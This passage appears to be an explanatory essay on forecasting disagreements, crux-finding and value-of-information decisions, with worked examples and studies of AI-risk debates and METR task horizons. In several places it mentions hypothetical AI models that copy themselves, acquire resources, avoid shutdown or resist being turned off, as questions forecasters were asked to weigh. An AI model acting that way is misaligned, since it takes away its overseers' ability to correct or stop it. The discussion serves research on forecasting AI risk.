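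Likelihood ratios from separate years multiply, so their logarithms add. The *expected evidence* from an observation is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio in favour of the true hypothesis. Statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. When both sides expect the same noise, it is:

expected evidence per year = (difference in drift)² / (2 × variance) = 0.064² / 0.045 ≈ 0.09

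Odds of ten to one require 2.3 of these units (the natural logarithm of 10), so a forecaster who starts at even odds typically needs about 25 years of prices. The question about a cost below 50 will have been settled 15 years earlier. After 25 years, the odds will have reached ten to one in favour of the true hypothesis only about half the time, and about one time in seven they will favour the false one.

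Two years of prices do little to show which drift is right. Someone who picks the drift nearer to the average of the two yearly changes will be right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. That average has a standard deviation of 0.106, while the halfway point between the drifts is only 0.032 from each. After ten years, the same method is right 75% of the time.

Collecting prices every month wouldn't help. In this model only the total change over the period is evidence about the drift, and twelve monthly changes add up to the same total as one yearly change. With autocorrelation at θ = 0.63, the value that fitted Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, evidence about the drift builds up roughly half as fast, so the 25 years become almost 50.

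The calculation also assumes that one side is exactly right. If the true drift is −0.068, the odds will fluctuate without favouring either side for long. A forecaster who thinks this likely should estimate the drift from all the data instead of choosing between two values.

### Watching ten products

Suppose ten unrelated technologies have the same volatility and the same gap between trend and expert forecasts. If one side is right about all ten, a year of data on all of them gives ten times as much evidence about which side is right as a year of data on one. Reaching odds of ten to one then takes about two and a half years.

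Technologies are rarely unrelated. A rise in interest rates or a shipping crisis can push up ten costs at once, and ten prices affected by one surprise are not ten separate pieces of evidence. If the yearly shocks to any two products have correlation r, then n products provide as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) unrelated ones:

| Correlation between shocks | Unrelated products that ten are worth | Years to reach ten to one |
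|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 14 |
| 1 | 1 | 25 |

Adding more products soon adds little information. At a correlation of 0.2, even a thousand products provide less information than five unrelated ones. A forecaster who wants a quick answer should therefore look for products in different industries, with different materials and customers, before adding more from the same industry.

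Each side may be right about some of the ten. In that case the records show which side is right more often, but the forecaster still has to judge which group his own product belongs to.

### Which data bear on which disagreement

Waiting for new prices is usually the slowest way to learn. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts the premises of arguments about AI risk on a podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. A cost forecast shouldn't contain moral premises, but people can disagree about it for several other reasons, and each requires different data.

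Past records of other products can help show whether trends like this one persist, through hindcasts and counts of how often such trends have broken. Suppose the trend's supporters think that one in ten products with twenty steady years behind it will slow to the experts' pace over the next ten years, while the experts think half will. If the supporters are right, and the forecaster can tell without error which past products slowed, he needs about six products for the evidence to favor their view by ten to one. But prices are noisy, and ten years of them put a product in the right group only 75% of the time, which raises the number to about 28. Records covering all thirty years are scarce, but the forecaster can use existing ones instead of waiting for new ones.

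**Whether these experts are biased.** Testing this requires their own scored forecasts. The doubled spread assumes that their 90% ranges contain the outcome only 59% of the time. Each past outcome inside a range therefore favours good calibration by about 1.5 to 1, and each one outside favours overconfidence by about 4 to 1, so two misses outweigh six hits. If the experts are that overconfident, about seven scored forecasts on unrelated subjects should be enough to reach odds of ten to one. A year of the product's prices is much weaker evidence about the experts than their old forecasts are.

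**Whether a named obstacle is real.** The engineer claimed that one material, which makes up 15 of the product's cost of 100, can't get any cheaper. The forecaster can measure that material's cost per unit of product. Suppose this cost varies by only about 5% a year around its path, and the rival claim is that its logarithm will fall by 0.10 a year, as with the product's other costs. One year of measurements then supplies 2 units of expected evidence, almost enough for odds of ten to one. The product's total price over the same year would supply about 0.005 units, because the obstacle changes the expected total by less than two percentage points and the noise in the total is much larger. Measuring this material's cost doesn't test any other obstacles.

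No measurement can settle whether the two sides mean the same thing, so the remedy is to rewrite the question. The price record might cover the product as it leaves the factory, while the experts think of the cost once it is installed. Suppose installation costs as much as the product does today and isn't getting cheaper. If the product falls from 100 to 37, the installed cost falls from 200 to 137, which is 68% of today's figure. The experts' median was 70%, so the two sides would hardly disagree, and rewriting the question would show this without waiting for 25 years of prices.

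### Cruxes and conditional forecasts

A *crux* is a question whose answer would move at least one side's forecast substantially. To find one, the forecaster can ask each side for *conditional forecasts*, which are forecasts of the main outcome on the assumption that some earlier event does or doesn't happen. Suppose the event is that the cost of the disputed material falls by a fifth within two years:

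| | Trend's supporters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a cost below 50, now | 70% | 22% |
| Chance that the material gets a fifth cheaper | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of a cost below 50 if it does | 75% | 50% |
| Chance of a cost below 50 if it doesn't | 62.5% | 15% |

The last row follows from the other three, because a present forecast has to equal the average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the chance of each answer. If a forecaster expects to raise her forecast whichever answer comes, she should raise it now.

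The Forecasting Research Institute ranks possible cruxes with two measures. It calls the first "value of information", a term that usually means what an observation is worth to somebody making a decision. The institute's version ignores decisions and measures the *expected belief change* within one side. With U for the main outcome and C for the crux:

- KL(a, b) = a·ln(a/b) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))
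- expected belief change = P(C) × KL(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U if not C), P(U))

The institute often expresses the result as a percentage of the maximum, which is what the same person would expect to gain from learning the outcome itself. Learning the material's cost is worth about 9.5% of the maximum to the experts and 1.4% to the trend's supporters, who are already fairly sure the cost will fall.

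The second measure, the "value of discrimination", is the *expected convergence* between sides. It starts from the KL divergence in both directions, which for two probabilities p and q comes to:

disagreement = (p − q) × (ln odds of p − ln odds of q)

Expected convergence is today's disagreement minus the average disagreement after the answer is known. The sides also disagree about how likely each answer is, so the institute takes the geometric mean of their odds, which here gives a 38% chance that the material gets cheaper. If it does, the gap between the sides shrinks from 48 percentage points to 25. Otherwise the gap stays at about 48. The probability-weighted average is 39 points, and on the institute's logarithmic scale the expected disagreement falls by nearly a quarter. A negative result means that the sides would be expected to disagree more after learning the answer.

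An important event can still score badly, because both measures also depend on its probability. An earthquake that destroyed the only mine for the material would change everyone's forecast, but if all the forecasters give it a one-in-a-thousand chance, watching for it is a poor plan.

### Twenty-two people on AI catastrophe

In an *adversarial collaboration*, scientists with opposing views work together to design decisive tests (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*). This is easiest when the tests can be run straight away. Bowes (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity*, reports two American studies with 6,181 participants that tested rival hypotheses about political ideology and how readily people update their beliefs in response to evidence.

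The Forecasting Research Institute tried the procedure in April and May 2023 on a question that nobody can test directly, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It defined such a catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse of the population or economy lasting at least a million years. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give the detailed results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and published an article on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

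The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers. It chose them because they disagreed. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They read, argued online, and met in pairs every two weeks to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. They and the study's researchers came up with about 250 ideas.

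The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of that small convergence came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the forecasts moved so little, since each group could summarise the other's main arguments well.

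One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought this counted heavily against the concerned group. He reasoned that if a long argument fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough. His reasoning would be more persuasive if those records covered comparable questions. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that most evidence on judgmental forecasting concerns geopolitical questions up to two years ahead, and in the institute's earlier tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy did not predict their views about 2100.

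The question that would bring the most pairs together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, counting both a quick and a more careful version of the question.

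The pair with the median result, under the aliases Blake and Yael, shows how little that meant:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe, now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that testers find the capabilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

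On the institute's scale, the answer would on average remove about 5% of their disagreement, or roughly one percentage point of the gap. (The report calculates an expected gap of 21.5 points by applying the logarithmic percentage to the gap. Averaging the last two gaps directly gives 21.7.) If testers found the capabilities, both Blake and Yael would become more worried and the gap would widen. The expected convergence comes from the likelier case, in which testers find nothing and Yael becomes less worried.

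Other questions mattered mainly to one side. The concerned group's most informative question due by 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. The median sceptic would not have changed his forecast in response, so the question was expected to widen the disagreement between the median pair by about 10%. The sceptics' most informative question was whether the median superforecaster would give AI-caused extinction at least a 5% chance. Each group's question was about whether people it already trusted would change their minds, presumably because that would mean something persuasive had happened.

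A question can be a poor crux even when two groups expect different answers. The concerned group's median chance of world economic growth above 15% in some year before 2070 was 43%, the sceptics' was 2%, and the two groups' ranges did not overlap. But across both groups, ten people said such growth would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some saw it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, others as a sign that people could control powerful AI. On balance, learning the answer would be expected to move the groups further apart.

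A low starting forecast also limits how likely any question is to raise it much. Someone at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to later believing 1% or more, because the average of their possible later forecasts would then exceed 0.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that people who disagree strongly are unlikely to have one crux that would close much of the gap, since otherwise they would already disagree less. There is an exception in an illustration the institute invented, where one person gives explosive growth a 1% chance and another gives it 44%, but both think it would make extinction very likely. Learning whether explosive growth will happen would remove almost all of their disagreement, but the 22 participants had no such question.

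The institute learned more about the disagreement by also asking about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including the loss of half the world's population and a large fall in human well-being. For the period to 2100, the median forecasts were 35% for the concerned group and 7.6% for the sceptics, a ratio of about five, compared with well over a hundred on the original question. For the next thousand years, the medians were 40% and 30%. Much of the original disagreement was therefore about how soon things might go wrong and whether anyone would survive, and the two groups should be arguing about those questions. The closer agreement doesn't show that either group is right, because nobody can score a forecast for the year 3023.

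### Asking experts for the questions

The institute also tried building cruxes from interviews. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk for *Conditional Trees* (2024). Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability a lot. Interviewees could then assume that one event had happened and name another that would matter next. The result is a *conditional tree*, a branching diagram of events with a probability at each branch.

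McCaslin and colleagues turned these events into 75 questions with clear rules for deciding the answers. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how learning whether it happened would change their forecast of extinction. To check whether the interviews had helped, the researchers compared 13 of the questions with ten popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher on expected belief change than all ten from the websites.

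Among questions resolving in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites, a difference that would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time. The ratio was eleven for questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, but that result was not statistically significant. One of the best questions for 2030 was whether AI systems would seriously restrict people's lives in some country, for instance by keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election. It scored 3.55% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best question from the websites.

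The comparison was tilted in favour of the interviews, because users of forecasting websites pick questions that interest them, and nobody had written those ten to reveal anything about extinction. The ninefold difference is also between two small quantities, since even the interview questions mostly moved the superforecasters only a little. Still, the result supports asking people what would change their minds before deciding what to measure. The full process took more than 20 interviews, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews with only one or two questions drawn from each.

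### Small samples and broken promises

With 11 people in a group, one unusual participant can change which question ranks first. Rosenberg and colleagues drew new groups at random from the same participants, allowing repeats, and checked how often the ranking stayed the same. The rankings of a few top questions were stable, but many of the others could have come in almost any order. The ratings in the conditional-trees study come from eight people, all relatively sceptical about AI risk. Neither study can support a claim that one question is slightly better than another.

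A deeper problem is that people may not stick to their conditional forecasts. In the adversarial collaboration, participants considered what would follow if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After about ten minutes' thought, the concerned participants' median forecast of existential catastrophe in that case was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a version of the question, their median was 17%, below the group's starting forecast, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

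Some of the project's participants also reacted differently from how they had predicted. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would hardly change their forecasts, yet a few lowered their forecasts substantially during the same eight weeks because policymakers were paying more attention to AI. General attention differs from a specific law, but the contrast is a reason to doubt people's predictions about what would change their minds.

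People can also agree on a question's wording but imagine different events. One person asked about an AI that resists being shut down may picture a machine defying a government, while another pictures a harmless program that technically meets the definition. With the invented product, if a temporary subsidy makes the material a fifth cheaper, the experts may reasonably refuse to move to 50%, even though the event has happened as described. The question should therefore exclude subsidies, or ask about the amount of material in each unit as well as its price.

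A forecaster can test conditional forecasts by including some events that will be settled within months. He should write down each person's present forecast, the two conditional forecasts and the reasons for them, then ask for a new forecast once the event is settled. If an expert who said she would move from 22% to 50% stays at 22%, she should be able to name something else that has changed or a mistake in her earlier reasoning. If she can't, he should give less weight to her other conditional forecasts, including those that can't be checked for years.

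## Deciding whether more information is worth its cost

Suppose a firm can spend 40 now on a factory that returns 100 in today's money if the invented product costs less than 50 in ten years, and nothing otherwise. At the pooled probability of 46%, investing has an expected gain of 0.46 × 100 − 40, or 6, so a firm that had to choose today should invest. The firm could instead commission a study or wait for more price data, but both have costs.

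Information is valuable to this firm only if it could change the firm's decision. If the firm would invest regardless of what a study found, the study is worth nothing to the firm, even if it would settle an old argument between the trend's supporters and the experts.

### What a perfect answer is worth

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, showed how to value research before doing it. Five years later Ronald Howard asked what a construction firm should pay to learn the lowest rival bid before submitting its own. As *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) puts Howard's definition, the value of perfect information is the most that a decision maker would pay for it before ceasing to care whether he had it. If he cares only about the average amount of money he makes, that comes to:

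expected value of perfect information = E[payoff of the best action once the truth is known] − payoff of the action that is best on average now

E is the average over all the possibilities, each weighted by its probability. The result can't be negative, because he can ignore what he learns.

If the firm knew the future cost, it would invest only when the cost would be below 50. It would gain 60 in 46% of cases and nothing in the rest, for an average gain of 27.6. Investing now is worth 6, so perfect foresight adds 21.6.

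Raiffa and Schlaifer reach the same figure through the *opportunity loss*, the difference between what someone gets and what they would have got by choosing perfectly. If the firm invests, there is a 54% chance that the cost stays above 50 and the firm loses 40 it could have kept. Its expected opportunity loss is therefore 54% of 40, or 21.6. They recommend this method because the cost of a mistake is often easier to estimate than the total profit from each action.

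No research can give the firm perfect foresight, but the value of perfect foresight, 21.6, is the most that any research on this decision can be worth. *Beyond expected values* (2023), a paper on environmental decisions, recommends calculating this limit even when the proposed measurements will be far from perfect.

### What a real study is worth

For a study with uncertain results, the firm works out the best action after each possible result and averages over the results:

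expected value of sample information = E[payoff of the best action given the result] − payoff of the action that is best on average now

Subtracting the cost of the study gives what Raiffa and Schlaifer call the *expected net gain of sampling*.

Suppose a study could show for certain whether the trend's supporters or the experts are right. The future cost would still be uncertain. If the supporters are right, the chance of a cost below 50 is 70%, and investing is worth 30 on average. If the experts are right, the chance is 22%, and the firm would stay out because investing would lose 18 on average. If the firm considers both sides equally likely to be right, its expected gain with the study is 15, which is 9 more than it can expect today. Settling the dispute would therefore provide less than half of the value of perfect foresight. The rest would come from knowing the shocks of the next ten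 years, which the firm can't learn by studying the forecasters.

A more realistic study identifies the right side 80% of the time:

1. Half the time it favours the trend. The chance of a cost below 50 becomes 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 22%, or 60.4%, and investing is worth 20.4.
2. Half the time it favours the experts. The chance falls to 31.6%, investing would lose 8.4, and the firm stays out.
3. The average is 10.2, so the study adds 4.2.

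The firm should pay at most 4.2 for this study. A study that is right 90% of the time is worth 6.6, and one that is right 70% of the time is worth only 1.8. A study that is right 62.5% of the time is worth nothing, because a result favouring the experts would lower the chance only to 40%, where investing breaks even.

If the firm waits two years and checks only which forecast is closer to the data, it will identify the right one 62% of the time. Even if the data favoured the experts, the chance of a cost below 50 would be 40.2%, and the firm would still invest. Waiting two years would therefore not change its decision.

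But a firm that waited should not use the prices so crudely, because a lower price in two years is also closer to 50. In the simpler model, the drift must be either −0.10 or −0.036, and the chance of a cost below 50 starts at 49%. A firm that used the actual price would invest after two years if that price was below about 95, and otherwise stay out. This strategy is worth about 4.8 more than investing at once, provided the investment is still available on the same terms.

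Even weak evidence can be worth having in quantity. Two unrelated studies that are each right 62% of the time are worth nothing separately but about 1.3 together, because if both supported the experts' forecast, the chance would fall to 35% and the firm would save its 40. Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, notes earlier work showing that two pieces of information can be worth more or less together than the sum of their separate values.

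The level of proof worth paying for depends on the payoffs. Evidence only 1.67 times as likely under the experts' view as under the trend's is enough to bring the firm to its break-even point, so the firm doesn't need the previous section's standard of ten to one. Raiffa and Schlaifer complained that most users of statistics clung to the conventional levels of 5% and 95% out of something close to superstition.

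### An oil well and a seismic survey

Bickel gives an example in which two plausible shortcuts fail. An oil company is considering drilling a well whose value, after costs, follows a bell curve with a mean of $10 million and a standard deviation of $20 million. Drilling has a 31% chance of losing money. A seismic survey costs $2 million, and its results have a 0.5 correlation with the well's true value. Perfect information would be worth $3.96 million.

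One shortcut is to buy the survey because perfect information is worth more than the survey costs. Bickel cites a case where practitioners reasoned this way. The other treats a correlation of 0.5 as half of perfect information, which makes the survey worth about $2 million. Bickel's formula for a bell curve gives a different answer. With mean μ, standard deviation σ, correlation ρ, and a payoff of zero from not drilling:

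value of the survey = ρσ × [φ(c/ρ) − (c/ρ) × Φ(−c/ρ)], where c = μ/σ

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and Φ is the share of the curve's area to the left of that point. The formula applies when drilling looks worthwhile before the survey. It gives about $0.83 million, well below the survey's price, because most survey results would not change the company's decision to drill.

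Raising the survey's correlation by 25%, to 0.625, would raise its value by 80%, to $1.5 million. The company would do better to look for one good survey than to buy a mediocre one just because it is affordable.

These figures assume that the company cares only about its average profit. Bickel also considers a company that dislikes risk. In his example, risk aversion raises the value of perfect information to $4.90 million. By his formula, the survey's value rises to about $1.26 million, which is still too little to justify its cost.

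### Close to the threshold

The firm with the factory breaks even at a probability of 40%, because 40% of 100 is 40. The table shows how the value of information changes as the firm moves its weight from the experts alone (22%) to the trend alone (70%).

| Chance of a cost below 50 | Expected gain from the best choice now | Value of perfect foresight | Value of the study that is right 80% of the time |
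|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 0 | 13.2 | 0 |
| 30% | 0 | 18.0 | 1.0 |
| 38% | 0 | 22.8 | 5.6 |
| 40% | 0 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| 46% | 6 | 21.6 | 4.2 |
| 55% | 15 | 18.0 | 0.4 |
| 70% | 30 | 12.0 | 0 |

Both values peak at 40%, where the firm is indifferent between the two actions. Bickel reviews proofs that the peak falls at indifference for choices between two actions when only the average payoff shifts. Greater uncertainty does not always make information more valuable. Uncertainty is greatest at a probability of 50%, but the study is worth more to this firm at 38%.

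Near the 40% threshold, though, a firm loses almost nothing on average by picking the worse action. Research is worth most there because the outcome is uncertain and the firm has no strong reason to prefer either action in advance. If it can't get useful evidence cheaply, it can reasonably choose either one.

The choice of pooling rule can matter more than new data. Averaging the two probabilities gives 46%, and the firm invests. Precision weighting gives 38%, or 32% if the two forecasts have correlated errors, and the firm does not invest. If 32% is the right figure, investing based on the 46% estimate costs the firm 8 on average, nearly twice what the study is worth to a firm that estimates 46%.

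Some of the doubt about the rule comes from not knowing whether the experts used the price record, and the firm can ask them. The earlier correction for shared knowledge gave a chance of 72% if the experts ignored the record and 22% if they started from the trend. If the firm thinks these equally likely, its chance is 47%, and investing is worth 7. After a reliable answer, the firm would invest at 72%, for a gain of 32, and stay out at 22%, gaining nothing. The average gain is 16, so the answer is worth 9, as much as learning for certain which forecaster is right. The experts may not know the answer, but asking may take only one telephone call, which costs so little that even an unreliable answer could be worth having.

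Some doubt about the rule will remain. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers decision makers who allow a set of probabilities, and values information separately for each decision rule they might follow. Here, perfect foresight is worth between 19 and 24 at every probability from 32% to 46%. The firm can therefore know quite well what perfect foresight is worth, even while its advisers disagree about whether to invest.

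### Delay and acting in stages

The calculation so far assumes that the study takes no time. Suppose instead that it takes two years, and that a factory opening two years late misses some of its best sales and returns 80 instead of 100. If the study supports the trend, investing is then worth 0.604 × 80 − 40, or 8.3. That happens half the time, so waiting is worth 4.2 on average, compared with 6 for investing at once. Waiting therefore makes the firm worse off, even if the study is free. It pays only if the late factory would still return more than about 86.

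The same applies to watching prices for two years. In the model with two possible drifts, waiting has no net benefit if the return falls by about an eighth.

Information can also be useless because it arrives too late to act on. The 25 or so years of prices needed for odds of ten to one would end long after the factory's fate was settled. The experts' old forecasts already exist, so the firm could score them this month. Medical researchers allow for timing by counting the patients a decision will affect. *Cost-effectiveness of direct surgery versus preoperative octreotide therapy*, a study of treatments for pituitary tumours, describes multiplying the value of information per patient by the number of patients over the treatments' effective lifetime. If the research took half that lifetime, only patients in the second half could benefit.

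A firm can sometimes avoid the choice between acting and waiting by acting in stages. Suppose it spends 5 now on land and permits, which keeps the full return of 100 available, and decides on the other 35 when the study is finished:

1. If the study favours the trend, finishing the factory is worth 60.4 − 35, or 25.4.
2. If the study favours the experts, finishing is worth 31.6 − 35, which is negative, so the firm abandons the project.
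3. The average is 12.7. Subtracting the first 5 leaves 7.7, better than the 6 from building at once.

Staging helps only if the first stage is small. If the firm had to spend 10 at the start, only 30 would remain to be paid, and a factory with a 31.6% chance of returning 100 would be worth finishing. The firm would then build the factory regardless of what the study found, and the plan would be worth 6 again. In this example, staging adds value as long as the first stage costs less than 8.4. A firm that calls its first payment a pilot should check that some result would make it stop.

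Staging may also let the firm learn things it could not learn from any outside study, such as how much the permits cost. But a pilot can be misleading if the first site is unusually easy, and a rival may notice the firm's plans.

### Changing minds without changing the decision

The belief-change and convergence measures in the previous section leave out payoffs, so they can rank studies differently than a decision maker would. For example, the firm whose probability is 46% might consider two studies. Study A has a 10% chance of raising the probability to 90% and otherwise lowers it to 41%. Study B has about a 63% chance of raising it to 52% and about a 37% chance of lowering it to 36%.

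On the institute's logarithmic scale, A is expected to change beliefs about four times as much as B. But A is worth nothing to the firm, because the firm would invest whether A left its estimate at 41% or 90%. B is worth 1.5, because it could leave the estimate at 36%, and the firm would then stay out.

This doesn't matter if the aim is to understand a dispute or to find evidence useful for decisions nobody has thought of yet, but it makes the belief measures a bad way to allocate this firm's research budget. Medical research has a similar pair of methods, described in *Quantitative benefit–harm assessment for setting research priorities*. One favours research likely to reduce differences in how doctors treat the same condition, and the other estimates the effect of research on health and cost. If doctors are divided between two equally good treatments, the first method may favour a trial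 that would do patients little good.

No single number can rank all studies for all decisions. David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that everyone will prefer one study to another, whatever their payoffs, only when the second is equivalent to a scrambled version of the first. The study that is right 80% of the time meets this condition when compared with one that is right 62% of the time, because misreporting some of its results at random would make it equivalent to the second. Neither a study of material costs nor a survey of past expert forecasts is a scrambled version of the other, so which is better depends on the decision maker.

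### Two people who value the same study differently

Clara and Dan are each considering a separate factory on the terms above. Clara gives the trend a 90% chance of being right, and Dan gives it 10%. Clara puts the chance of a cost below 50 at 65%, so she would invest, while Dan puts it at 27%, so he wouldn't.

The study that is right 80% of the time is worth nothing to Clara or Dan, because it wouldn't change what either does. Clara would still think investing worthwhile if it favoured the experts, and Dan would still stay out if it favoured the trend. Someone who gave the two sides equal weight would pay up to 4.2 for the same study. So people who disagree strongly can all have good reason not to pay for evidence that an undecided person would buy.

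Raiffa and Schlaifer stress that whether to collect a sample, and how large to make it, depends critically on the prior. They say that people have an unavoidable responsibility to adopt a prior that reflects their best judgment. Clara and Dan should therefore ask whether they have given each other's opinion enough weight before they turn the study down. If each thinks the other is equally well informed, they should pool their views first, and they may then both want the study.

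If they have already done that and still disagree, they can look for a better study. One that is right 95% of the time is worth about 0.4 to Clara and 2.0 to Dan. They could fund it together at any price up to 2.4 without either paying more than it is worth to them. If they split the price equally, the limit is about 0.7, because above that Clara's half would be more than the study is worth to her.

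The position changes if they own equal shares of one firm and invest only if both agree. Without a study they do nothing, and Clara thinks they are wasting a good opportunity. Suppose they agree in advance to invest if the 80% study favours the trend. Clara expects her half to gain 10.6, while Dan expects his to lose 0.4. If the study costs less than about 10, Clara can pay for it, compensate Dan for his expected loss, and still expect to gain. An outsider who gave both views equal weight would also value the agreement at about 10 to the firm, since without it the firm would build nothing.

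The agreement has to come before the result. *Evaluating the relative contribution of data sources in a Bayesian analysis* (2020) points out that the standard calculation assumes the same prior is used to plan a study and to analyse it. That assumption fails when one person pays for the study and another decides what to do. A charity that gives the two sides equal weight might think the 80% study is worth 4.2, but if Clara alone decides, the study won't change what she does. To value the study, the charity should use Clara's prior to predict her action and its own to judge whether that action is good.

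### Common errors and the record in practice

People often measure what is easy to measure, even when the result wouldn't change their decision. In the invented product, a year of data on the disputed material's cost would be cheap to collect and would nearly settle whether the material can get cheaper. But it would save the firm nothing, because neither result would give the firm a reason to change its plan to invest. If the material can't get cheaper, the trend's chance of a cost below 50 falls from 70% to 58%. The experts' 22% already allows for the obstacle, so the average falls to 40%, where the firm breaks even by investing. If the material can get cheaper, the firm invests as planned.

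A second error is to assume that everyone will accept the result. For a firm at 46%, the 80% study has value only when it favours the experts and leads the firm not to invest. A 30% chance that the directors would dispute such a result and build anyway reduces the study's value from 4.2 to 2.9. The directors can protect that value by agreeing beforehand on the method and on what they will do after each result. If they can't agree, the firm should hesitate to pay for the study.

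Research can also become a reason to postpone a decision that the evidence already supports. *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2*, which advises people who run clinical trials, considers whether to telephone people to remind them to join a trial. Existing studies suggest that reminders multiply recruitment by between 1.25 and 3.02. The guidance puts the value of further research at 0 and the value of using reminders at about 342 per 1,000 trial participants. The size of the effect is still quite uncertain, but every figure in the range supports using reminders.

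Formal analyses of this kind have spread slowly in medicine, despite having strong advocates there. Minelli and Baio (2015), in *Value of Information*, an editorial in a medical journal, write that experts and other interested parties mostly set research priorities by consensus, which can be opaque and open to special interests. The review *Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies* screened 13 records and found only three that qualified.

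One of the three shows how much the answer can depend on the other inputs. It compared two treatments for a childhood leukaemia in Ireland, where about six patients a year would be affected. Perfect information was worth about €314,000 in the main analysis and about €1,150,000 when the analysts varied the treatment's price, because the price affected how close the decision was. Someone using only the first figure could have turned down a €500,000 trial that might have been worthwhile on the second.

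*Investing in new technology*, a paper on medical scanners, recommends these methods only "with considerable caution" and says the main barrier to sensible answers is completeness. An analysis that leaves out a serious possibility will undervalue research into it. The firm's calculation assumes that either the trend's supporters or the experts are right. If both could be badly wrong, the firm might be paying for a study that only compares two wrong answers.

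Counting published analyses doesn't show whether people who used them made better decisions. The arithmetic is sound given its inputs, but the inputs are judgments, and a precise value for a study can make it easy to miss that someone guessed the study's accuracy. Asking what the firm would do after each result is the simplest and most dependable part of the method. If the firm would do the same thing whatever the result, the study is useless for that decision, and the firm can see this without estimating any probabilities.

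### When to stop

The pituitary study calculated the value of perfect information first and planned finer calculations only if that value was high enough. A forecaster can use the same order:

1. Write down the possible actions and their payoffs, and find the probability at which the best action changes.
2. Calculate the value of perfect foresight. If it is less than the cheapest study would cost, including the cost of delay, decide now.
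3. For each study on offer, write down what you would do after each result. Drop any study that would never change the action, unless it could do so in combination with another.
4. Subtract the fee and the cost of delay from the value of each remaining study or combination. Compare the best of them with deciding now and with a small first stage.
5. Carry out the best option. If it is a study, update the probability and start again from step 2. Stop when nothing on offer is worth more than it costs.

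Suppose the firm buys the 80% study and it supports the trend, raising the chance of a cost below 50 to 60.4%. The firm should then build without buying a second, independent study of the same quality. At worst, the second study would cancel the first and return the chance to 46%, at which the firm would still invest, so it is worth nothing. If the first study had supported the experts' forecast, the chance would have fallen to 31.6%, and a second study could have raised it back to 46% and reversed the firm's decision. The second study would then have been worth 1.9, and the firm should have bought it at any lower price, provided the delay cost nothing.

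## A live dispute: AI progress and economic growth

METR, which tests AI models, measures the length of a software task by how long it takes skilled people. A model's *50% horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its *80% horizon* is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when some model would have an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen by the end of 2030, the median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

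Extending the trend gives an earlier date. On 8 May, shortly before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The calculation has three steps:

1. Eight hours is 2.58 times 3.1 hours.
2. The base-2 logarithm of 2.58 is 1.37, so the horizon has to double 1.37 times.
3. At four months per doubling, that takes five and a half months and ends in late October 2026. At seven months per doubling, it takes nine and a half months and ends in late February 2027.

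The range of four to seven months roughly covers METR's estimates for different periods. In January, METR (2026) published three doubling times for the 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a very similar trend in the 80% horizon.

| Part of the record | Doubling time | Eight hours reached, counting from 8 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | End of January 2027 |
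| Since 2023 | 131 days | Early November 2026 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | Early September 2026 |

The starting point matters about as much as the doubling time. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, and Mythos then doubled it in one step. A forecast that starts from 1.5 hours needs 2.4 doublings, which would be complete between February and September 2027. Farmer and Lafond's advice to start from the latest value suits prices, because we can observe them directly and surprises in them tend to last. But a horizon is an estimate, and an error in one model's estimate is no guide to the next model's horizon. The right starting point is probably between 1.5 and 3.1 hours.

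### The slowdown in the panel's answers

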